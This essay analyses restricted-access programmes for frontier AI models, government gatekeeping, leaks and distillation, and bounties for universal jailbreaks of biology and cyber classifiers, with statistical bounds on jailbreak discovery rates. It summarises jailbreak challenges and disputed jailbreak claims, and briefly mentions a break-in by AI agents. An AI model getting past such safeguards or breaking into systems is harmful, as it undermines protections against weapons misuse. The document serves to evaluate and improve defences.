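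Rerouting blocked requests to another model protects people only if that model is much weaker or has good safeguards of its own. On a benchmark for designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Anthropic reports 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%, below Opus 5.5. The benchmark does not test weapon-making, and the gap may be wider on more dangerous tasks. But if Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 5.5, it relies heavily on Opus's own classifiers.

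### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic has given exemptions to hand-vetted users since at least May 2025. The more capable Mythos models needed a larger arrangement, which Anthropic developed with the US government. It enrolled the first participants while still setting up the programme. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* said that the programme was established and that Anthropic expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. By November, Anthropic was inviting life science researchers to apply for Mythos 5.2 through what it now calls the Life Sciences Verification Program.

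The programme gives approved professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work. Including Opus and Sonnet makes sense given the protein-design scores, since for at least some tasks a researcher may gain more from having the blocks removed than from moving to a stronger model.

Working with the government could help Anthropic spot an applicant who is a front for a foreign weapons programme, since intelligence agencies may know things an application form would not reveal. Such cooperation also makes access depend on US policy. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time in 2026, and Anthropic restored access for some US organisations after the government lifted export controls on the model. A laboratory abroad that builds its research around such a model could lose access for reasons unrelated to its own conduct.

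### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, whose funding will include access to AI companies' models. The terms appear in The St Kitts Nevis Observer. The government is contributing £100 million. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, with trusted access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support. Google DeepMind has promised research collaboration, but says only that it "will look to provide" access.

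Up to two-thirds of the £300 million is therefore in kind, and the value of a model credit depends on the price its seller sets. Anthropic charges Mythos 5.2 customers at least $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what it charged for Mythos Preview in April. Such price changes make the £300 million total a poor guide to how much research the Lab can do.

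The Lab will be an independent non-profit organisation that works with the country's health, animal health and defence science agencies. According to Hindustan Times, its objectives are to speed up medical research and to make sure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. Its first projects are narrower, covering earlier detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. A head start is useful for much of this defensive work, because a good detection system does not have to be rebuilt for each pathogen.

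The arrangement also puts a public-interest body between the companies and the scientists. A company can vet the Lab once, and the Lab can then bring the models to partners such as the national biosecurity centres. How well this works will depend on whom the Lab allows to use the models and how closely it supervises their work.

### What blocked work costs

The rerouting in Fable 5 drew a backlash from AI researchers as soon as the model came out, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

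Access restrictions affected biologists the most. When Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted places to academic scientists, it limited those in biology and chemistry to Opus models, though its own protein-design results came from a combination of Mythos and Opus. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic acknowledged that its most capable model still blocked life science research for others, and called an access programme one of its highest priorities.

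Laboratories that do the same work equally safely can still differ in eligibility. Suppose two university laboratories, one in Ohio and one in Toronto, both study how immune cells recognise viruses, and neither university has an agreement with OpenAI. The head of the Ohio laboratory can apply through the Rosalind Academic Plan, which is open only to US universities. The Toronto laboratory needs an Enterprise or Business agreement first, unless its project is defensive enough for Rosalind Biodefense, which takes applicants from any country.

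Anthropic's reply is that a mistake in biology could be catastrophic, while a blocked question is an inconvenience. A simple calculation shows when that holds. Let $p$ be the share of requests of some kind that come from malicious users, $H$ the average harm from answering one of those, and $B$ the average benefit of answering an honest one. Blocking does more good than harm when

$$pH > (1-p)B$$

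Suppose an honest answer is worth $100 and one request in a million is malicious. Blocking is right if answering a malicious request does more than about $100 million of harm on average, counting the many plots that would fail anyway. If vetting cuts the malicious share to one in 100 million, that threshold rises to about $10 billion. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the calculation shows why it can be consistent for a laboratory to block the public and serve a vetted virologist who asks the same question.

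Anthropic also argues that the broad classifier let it release Fable 5 earlier, by weeks or months, than it otherwise could have. The earlier release helped programmers and lawyers but did little for virologists, whom Fable would not help either way. Virologists gain more from the access programmes, if they are admitted.

### Refusals, revocations and misuse

Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether the programmes admit the right people. OpenAI does not say in its guide to the models how many organisations have applied, how many it has rejected or whether it has ever withdrawn access. Anthropic's August and September announcements contain no such counts either. OpenAI says it receives too many Rosalind Biodefense proposals to give detailed feedback on those it rejects, though applicants may revise and resubmit.

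In September Anthropic reported that it had repeatedly shut down attempts at misuse, including research that could have supported work on biological weapons. The report met some scepticism, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. Neither that article nor Hindustan Times links the cases to vetted users, so they may all have involved ordinary accounts. If so, they are evidence about Anthropic's monitoring of the public and don't show how well its vetting works.

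## Where limited access fails

Anthropic and OpenAI do not report on their programme pages how many vetted users they have caught misusing a model, so outsiders cannot measure how often limited access fails. It can fail when a malicious applicant passes the vetting, or when an honest member later turns malicious or has their account stolen. It can also fail when the model or its answers leak, or when another developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model that people can use without applying.

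### Malicious applicants and stolen accounts

An example with invented numbers shows how the risks compare. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a programme and five of them are malicious. Vetting rejects 95% of the malicious applicants and, by mistake, 5% of the honest ones. Write $M$ for the number of malicious applicants, $m$ for the share of them that vetting misses, $H$ for the number of honest applicants, $r$ for the share of those it wrongly rejects, and $s$ for the share of honest accounts that thieves take over in a year. Then

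$$\text{malicious members}=Mm=5\times 0.05=0.25$$

$$\text{stolen accounts}=H(1-r)s=9{,}995\times 0.95\times 0.001\approx 9.5$$

The programme admits about 9,495 honest applicants. If just 0.1% of their accounts are stolen, stolen accounts outnumber malicious members by 38 to 1. Halving the theft rate would remove nearly five bad accounts on average, compared with 0.25 for perfect vetting. A company in this position should spend any additional money on login security rather than a longer application form, especially since vetting already turns away about 500 honest people, roughly 105 for each malicious one it stops.

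That conclusion depends on the assumed numbers. For each assumption, the table gives the value at which the two risks become equal if the other assumptions stay the same.

| Assumption | In the example | Value at which the risks are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicants among the 10,000 | 5 | About 186 |
| Honest accounts stolen in a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 38,000 |
| Stolen accounts that reach someone as dangerous as a malicious applicant | All | 1 in 38 |
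| Time a thief keeps an account, if a malicious member keeps his for a year | A year | About 10 days |

The last two rows seem the most likely to matter in practice. Many thieves want to resell access or save money, while someone who lies his way into a programme for dangerous work probably has a use for it in mind. Smaller changes, if they happen together, would also make vetting the more important defence. If one stolen account in ten reaches a dangerous person and the company closes each account within 30 days, those people have about 28 account-days a year between them, compared with about 91 for malicious members.

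The table omits vetting quality because no value of it reverses the result. Even if the programme admitted all five malicious applicants, thieves would still hold more accounts. But the number of malicious applicants depends on vetting, and much of the benefit of vetting may come from deterring such people from applying. If dropping the checks attracted 50 malicious applicants and all of them got in, they would easily outnumber the thieves.

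Closing stolen accounts quickly requires monitoring, which is harder when a customer doesn't let the AI company store prompts. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026, combining zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Monitoring still has to distinguish a thief from the account's owner, who may regularly break into systems with permission.

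Reports about the resale of ordinary accounts give some idea of how these routes work. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes research by Okta, an identity security company, which found more than half a dozen illicit services advertising access to AI models. One of them, Poison Claude, pools accounts that hold free introductory credits and charges customers 5% to 15% of the official price. A configuration error revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active. The operators seem to have opened these unvetted accounts themselves rather than stolen them. But if a vetted account were added to such a pool, many strangers could use it, so the 9.5 stolen accounts in the example could give access to far more than 9.5 people.

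Resellers also get past checks on organisations. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*, citing a South Korean newspaper, reports that brokers who supply Claude to users in China have founded front firms abroad, some in the United States, to get business contracts for the model. A broker who founded such a firm early enough could also meet the one-year registration rule in Anthropic's cyber programme.

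Honest members who later turn malicious are harder to count, because approving an organisation also gives its staff access. Suppose each of the 9,495 honest accounts in the example has ten users, and one user in 50,000 turns malicious in a year. About 1.9 users would then turn malicious that year, more than seven times the number of malicious applicants who were admitted. Screening applicants cannot stop these users, because they had no bad intentions when they passed it.

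### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

The best-documented failure so far involved an insider who was not an admitted Glasswing partner. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the group combined that person's access with information from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training company, to guess where Anthropic had put the model.

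The incident became public because a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose reporters also saw documents. It is unclear whether Anthropic's own monitoring had detected anything by then. The company said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Bloomberg reported that the group still had access about two weeks after the announcement.

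The group seems to have done little harm. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* relays that the members built simple websites to test the model and did not use it for cyberattacks. The same source claimed they could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic had found no sign that the access went beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems. Most of these details come from one unnamed person, so they deserve some caution.

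It is also unclear what Anthropic changed afterwards. In late April, VKTR, a trade publication, noted that the company had not confirmed how the group got in or whether it had cut off their access. By October, Anthropic's rules for its higher cyber tiers covered devices, networks and background checks on staff. Those controls are relevant to this kind of failure, but they apply to customers, and the weak point in April was a supplier.

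David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak was "bound to happen". About 40 companies had access, and he thought that this probably meant thousands of people. His reasoning is easy to put into numbers. If each of $n$ people independently has a probability $p$ of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

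If each company gives access to 100 people and one person in 10,000 leaks it, the chance of at least one leak is about 33% with 40 companies and about 86% with 200, roughly the size Glasswing reached in June. The number of people per company and the leak rate are both invented, and the estimate excludes suppliers like the one in this case, who add to the risk. A larger programme protects more defenders but makes it less realistic to plan on nobody leaking access.

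Lindner went further, concluding that if a random forum could breach the model, China must already have done so. That doesn't follow, because the forum had a member with a contractor's access, which a foreign intelligence service may or may not have had.

### Leaked models and leaked answers

The forum users apparently had access to Mythos Preview but not a copy of it, so Anthropic could still shut them out. Theft of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, would be much worse. A thief could run the model on their own machines, remove its refusals and ignore account bans.

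A competitor can also copy some of a model's ability by training another model on a large number of its answers, which is called distillation. DT Next reports that Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so checking accounts one at a time might not reveal anything odd. In September Anthropic also accused Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to pass their own customers' prompts to Claude and present the replies as their models' work, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026).

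These are claims by one competitor about others, and they concern ordinary accounts. Vetting makes distillation harder, since thousands of fake firms would have to pass it. But a less restricted model's answers are more useful to someone copying it, because they include material that the public version withholds. Anthropic warns that copied models may lack its safeguards.

### How long restriction buys time

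Limited access loses most of its protective value once anyone can download a model that does the same things. The latest estimate of how long that takes is from 16 October 2026, when *Open-weight models*, by the research institute Epoch AI, put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability. The leading open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

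Other estimates are shorter. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured a gap of four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten in its earlier internal tests. The four-month figure comes from narrow cyber tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On long simulated intrusions, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, released seven months before it in November. The seven-month figure is probably more relevant to a catastrophic attack, which would take many steps. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models.

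Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months. The institute's estimate in October 2025 was three months. The tests differ, so these numbers are not reliable evidence of a trend. None of them measures help with biological weapons, where the delay could be longer or shorter.

These figures are also hard to use for planning a restriction, because they measure past gaps. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of benchmark data, distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. In its example, DeepSeek's open model R1 matched the score of OpenAI's o1-preview on one test 4.3 months later. That is the backward-looking gap, and someone deciding in September 2024 how long o1-preview's abilities would stay exclusive could not have known it. A laboratory that restricts a model today needs the forward-looking gap, which it can only guess from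 past ones.

The guess is least reliable just after a sudden advance. AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. If open models trail by the usual six to seven months, they will catch up in October or November. If the jump was unusually hard to copy, defenders have longer.

Defenders need most of the head start that limited access gives them. Suppose an open model matches a restricted one after 6.5 months, defenders take two months to find and confirm the serious flaws, and developers take three more to repair them. Everybody then has six weeks to install the repairs. If the gap shrinks to four months, attackers have the model a month before the repairs are ready. Admitting partners a month late has the same effect as shortening the gap by a month.

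Attackers may not need a model as good as the restricted one, either. In a report of 29 October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits after developers had published the fixes but before users had received them. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Each flaw that vetted defenders repair therefore gives attackers another fix to work from, unless developers shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Access programmes cannot shorten that time, and closing accounts does not stop an attacker who runs the model on their own computer.

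### Government becomes a gatekeeper

Until President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, the laboratories alone decided whom to admit. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of cyber capability and has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determine which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

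The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the scheme could give agencies time before a model's release to find how it could be abused. It also notes that major developers could decline to take part, and that a federal store of sensitive details about models could attract attackers. Open-weight models are reportedly outside the framework so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. If so, the government's review omits the models that their makers cannot restrict or recall after release.

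On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used a different, compulsory power. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that the company understood the government had learnt of a way to jailbreak Fable.

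Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. In the demonstration it reviewed, Fable had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent process. The company has an obvious stake in its account of the jailbreak, though the account had some outside support. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook's parent company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks that other public models didn't already pose. The government has not published enough of its evidence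 for anyone to check the opposite view.

The industrial security company Dragos and the network company Cisco kept their access to the earlier preview of Mythos after the cut-off, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*).

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. This makes sense if officials thought the safeguards could fail. The two versions share an underlying model, so a member of the public who broke Fable's safeguards thoroughly enough would have something close to Mythos without any vetting. It is unclear whether a narrow jailbreak justified that worry. Fable was back in use by August, when Anthropic narrowed its biology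 blocks.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day. At the administration's request, it limited the model to about 20 customers that the administration had approved, and did not name them. But OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", and it expected a broader release within weeks.

It remains hard to tell who qualifies for the trusted-partner programme. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that membership may be among the most sought-after in corporate America, but that people outside the administration are confused about the list. On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that trusted-partner status had no public criteria, so nobody could properly assess whether an organisation was eligible. The NSA director also sets the standard for covered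 models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check on errors.

### Who may defend themselves

Critics object that a few companies and officials now decide which organisations get the best defensive tools. A power company outside the programme faces the same attackers as one inside it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. It also points out that selective access lets the laboratories earn money from models they call too dangerous to sell openly. Security vendors with access may build products that their rivals can't match.

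The objection is stronger when officials choose who gets access. A company that OpenAI rejects can try Anthropic, at least in principle, but a company that the government keeps off its list may get access from neither. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* warns that the government may also ask approved partners to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration.

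A laboratory that releases a model openly also makes a choice for people who never agreed to it. If the model can find and exploit flaws, a small hospital gets it and so do the people who want to extort the hospital, but the hospital may have no one who can use it. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that openness favours defence, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. A critic in the same Next Web article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face has many AI engineers, so its experience is little evidence of how a small hospital would fare.

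Some restriction therefore seems justified while the gap lasts, but that does not justify every way of choosing who gets access, and the June directive used a particularly crude one. If three of the five malicious applicants and 4,000 of the honest ones in the invented pool of 10,000 were foreign nationals, a ban on foreign nationals would reject 60% of the malicious applicants and 40% of the honest ones. The vetting in the example rejects 95% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones. The ban would do better if the government cared only about foreign intelligence services, but a service could still get through by recruiting an American or stealing an American's account.

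The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on what an organisation does, and that federally funded research centres, which have no stake in the outcome, assess the capability tests. Running a water system or maintaining a widely used program is difficult to fake even when everyone knows that it counts, though secret criteria would make impersonation harder. The Federation concedes that outside assessment would take extra time. With a gap of six or seven months, one extra month would use up about a seventh of the time the restriction can gain.

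A restriction should also end when the reason for it does. Once attackers can download an equally capable model, denying a hospital access to the restricted one no longer keeps that capability from attackers. Neither the order nor the June directive, as Anthropic described it, included an end date or a test for when to lift the restriction.

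## Bounties for breaking misuse safeguards

Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so restricting Mythos works only while users can't get past Fable's classifiers. Anthropic and OpenAI pay outsiders to find ways past safeguards like these. The practice comes from software security, where companies have long rewarded people who report flaws instead of exploiting them. Safety bounties use some of the same infrastructure, including HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with freelance testers. But a jailbreak is harder to define, judge and fix than a software flaw.

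### What the company is paying for

An online shop might have a flaw that lets a customer open a stranger's invoice by changing one digit in the web address. A tester can demonstrate this with two accounts of her own, and once an engineer adds the missing check, the trick stops working. Nobody disputes that it was a flaw, and the most sensitive thing in the report is an invoice.

A classifier learns from examples what to block, so engineers repair it by training it on more examples rather than by adding a missing check. The retrained classifier may still miss similar wordings and may block some harmless ones.

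Someone also has to judge whether the jailbreak succeeded. A vague paragraph about how bacteria grow offers no more than a textbook, a precise protocol could be a serious help, and many answers fall in between. The only convincing proof is the forbidden answer itself, so a successful report leaves both the tester and the grader with a copy.

Anthropic runs separate bounty programmes for software flaws and for breaking misuse safeguards, and excludes jailbreaks from the software programme. As of May 2026, the software programme asks for steps that reproduce the flaw, pays only the first person to report it, and makes one payment for several flaws with the same cause. These rules work because an engineer can reproduce a software flaw and trace it to a cause.

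### From application to payment

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), last updated in March, sets out the terms for jailbreaks. The program focuses narrowly on universal jailbreaks that get past Anthropic's classifiers and produce detailed, highly specific information about biological threats. Anthropic occasionally adds a targeted round on classifiers it hopes to launch.

Applicants fill in a form, and Anthropic invites those it accepts through HackerOne. Participants must sign a confidentiality agreement before they join. Anthropic then gives them free access to a copy of its most advanced deployed model, with the same classifiers, and they may use it only for authorised attacks. It also gives them a set of harmful biological questions that a jailbreak must get the model to answer. The questions are secret, which makes sense because the list could help attackers by showing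 what Anthropic most wants to keep from them.

The answers are scored for detail and accuracy against an internal rubric. Accuracy needs checking because a jailbreak can make the model worse at the subject, so an answer that looks like a breach may be wrong. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that some jailbreaks cut a Claude model's score on doctoral-level science questions from 74% to as low as 32%.

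Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, on a sliding scale and at its sole discretion. Its engineers then adjust the classifiers.

OpenAI's rounds are similar. Participants apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and try to get the model to answer a fixed set of questions. OpenAI usually requires one prompt that gets every question answered from a clean chat, so participants cannot first use a long conversation to make the model more compliant.

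### Two tests of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic was already paying invited researchers to find safety problems in its public models, and in 2024 it extended the offer to a protection system it had not yet released. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as CBRN weapons and cybersecurity, according to its announcement, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*.

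The system was Constitutional Classifiers. Its "constitution" is a list of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to write many example requests and answers, then translates some into other languages and rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains two classifiers on these examples, one to check what the user sends and the other to check what the model writes.

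Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a two-month test in which 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by a prototype. Nobody found a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. A chatbot that refused everything would have had a perfect score, so the result is hard to interpret without the refusal rate.

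Anthropic then built a more practical version, which cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It required 23.7% more computation and increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, a difference too small to be statistically significant in the sample.

The public challenge tested this newer system, and four of 339 participants passed all eight questions. It ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, with questions about chemical weapons, and participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. The four successful individuals or teams got through on the sixth and seventh days. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that one used a universal jailbreak, one a borderline-universal jailbreak, and two a series of separate ones. The borderline-universal jailbreak involved feeding the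 model parts of an answer.

Anthropic paid $20,000 for the universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first participant to pass all eight questions by any method. It had promised nothing to the others but paid them too, which brought the total to $55,000.

The prototype may have been stronger, since it refused far more readily, but the two tests also differed in other ways. The public challenge had eight questions on one type of weapon, while the prototype's test had ten on several, so a jailbreak had to work on fewer questions and a narrower subject. Participants in the public challenge could also use an automated grader to find out quickly whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to try the instructions out, which is slower and much harder. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep building on partial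 successes.

Luck could account for the difference as well. If the prototype had been exactly as hard to break as its successor, with one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours would have been

$$e^{-3000/3700}\approx 0.44$$

A result of zero in one test and one in the other is therefore weak evidence of any difference in strength.

Anthropic has since redesigned the system. A lightweight check of the model's internal activity now screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which assesses the request and the answer together. Anthropic says the new system adds about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless requests over a month of real traffic. Red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts.

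### The biology programmes since 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) raised its top reward to $25,000 for a short round on unreleased classifiers, then moved the participants to a programme on its new model, Claude Opus 4. It also began to accept reports of universal jailbreaks circulating on social media and forums, even from people who had not invented them.

OpenAI started two months later with ChatGPT agent. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get all ten biological and chemical questions answered with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the rewards but required that the attempt not trigger moderation. This made the test more realistic, because an attacker who triggers moderation with the first question may lose the account before reaching the tenth.

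In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the challenge to five biological questions and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. OpenAI no longer promised a fixed sum for answers that took several prompts, but could still reward partial success. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the round into a standing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The programme covers GPT-5.6, and OpenAI intends to continue it with later models.

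| Programme | Target | Task | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Unreleased classifiers | Ten CBRN questions, one jailbreak | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Public demonstration | Eight chemical questions | $20,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Unreleased classifiers | CBRN questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 |
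| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten questions without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Latest deployed classifiers | Biological questions | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Five biological questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | OpenAI's set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

OpenAI's four announcements give the terms but not the number of participants, the hours they spent, or whether anyone has won. OpenAI may have raised the reward because nobody had succeeded when it was $25,000, or because it now had more to protect. Alongside the biology programme, OpenAI runs a Safety Bug Bounty and a Security Bug Bounty, and directs researchers with broader interests to them.

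It is unclear whether Google, Meta or xAI pays outsiders for jailbreaks of this kind. Google is helping Anthropic draft a severity scale for jailbreaks, but this does not commit Google to paying for them.

### Fable 5 before and after release

Before Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it ran an external bounty that produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* gives this as evidence for the model's cybersecurity classifiers, so it isn't evidence about biology. The same announcement says AISI "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models calls breaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

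The first public claim of a jailbreak came within days. A well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots that, he said, showed Fable giving useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply: some of the answers had not come from Fable, and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also said that he had worn down the model's own reluctance without disabling the separate classifiers. Screenshots cannot settle this, because the dispute is about how much the answers would help someone. (Explosives would not have earned a reward in any case, since Anthropic's bounties cover biology and cyber.)

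Amazon's researchers found the method that led to the export directive of 12 June. Anthropic had called it a narrow jailbreak, and later tests supported that description. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration exploit. Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of bug bounties who says she was the only outside expert to read the report behind the ban, denied that any jailbreak had occurred, according to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*.

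Part of the disagreement comes from the safety margin, which Fable's classifiers have for cyber requests as well as for biology. Amazon's method got Fable to do work inside that margin. A tester can fairly call this a failure because the safeguard was supposed to block the request, while Anthropic can fairly respond that the output wasn't dangerous.

Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but interrupts routine coding more often. On 30 June Anthropic said that no one had discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and it opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of the model.

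Anthropic made a different claim about the next version, Fable 5.1, reporting no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. If "critical" means the top level of the company's draft severity scale, this does not rule out serious jailbreaks one level down.

### What 1,000 hours without a success can show

Let $\lambda$ be the average number of universal jailbreaks that testers find per hour. If successes arrive independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which an empty result would happen only 5% of the time:

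$$e^{-1000\lambda}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{1000}\approx 0.003\text{ per hour}$$

That is about one success every 330 hours. If jailbreaks were any easier to find, the Fable 5 bounty would have produced at least one more than 95% of the time. An attacker as skilled as the testers, working for $t$ hours at that rate, would succeed with probability

$$1-e^{-\lambda t}=1-0.05^{\,t/1000}$$

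which is 26% for 100 hours and 95% for 1,000.

These are upper bounds, not estimates. The bounty cannot rule out a 26% chance of success for an attacker with 100 hours, but an empty result is also consistent with a true rate of one success in a million hours, or zero.

The table applies the same method to Anthropic's four tests, treating the reported hours as exact. The public challenge had one success, so its bound is the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing one success or none.

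| Test | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | Upper bound per hour | Upper bound for 100 hours of attack | Upper bound for 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype classifiers | 3,000 | 0 | 0.0010 | 10% | 63% |
| Public challenge | 3,700 | 1 | 0.0013 | 12% | 72% |
| Redesigned classifiers | 1,700 | 0 | 0.0018 | 16% | 83% |
| Fable 5 cyber bounty | 1,000 | 0 | 0.0030 | 26% | 95% |

The public challenge gives a tighter bound than the Fable 5 bounty because testers spent more hours on it, even though the challenge produced one universal jailbreak and the bounty produced none. Testers would have to work for about 30,000 hours without a success to bring the 100-hour bound for Fable 5 down to 1%.

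All of this assumes a constant rate, which the public challenge gives reason to doubt. All four participants who passed every question did so in the last two of seven days. If the hours had been spread evenly and success had been equally likely in every hour, the chance of that would have been $(2/7)^4$, or 0.7%. Effort was probably uneven, particularly as Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day. But even if half the hours fell in the last two days, the chance would be about 6%.

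The likely explanation is that someone who has spent 50 hours on a classifier has learned things about it that a beginner doesn't know. The average participant spent only about 11 hours on the public challenge and 16 on the prototype. If a jailbreak took 40 hours of learning, 50 testers working 20 hours each would put in 1,000 hours and find nothing, while one patient attacker might find it within two weeks. The 26% could be too low for such an attacker.

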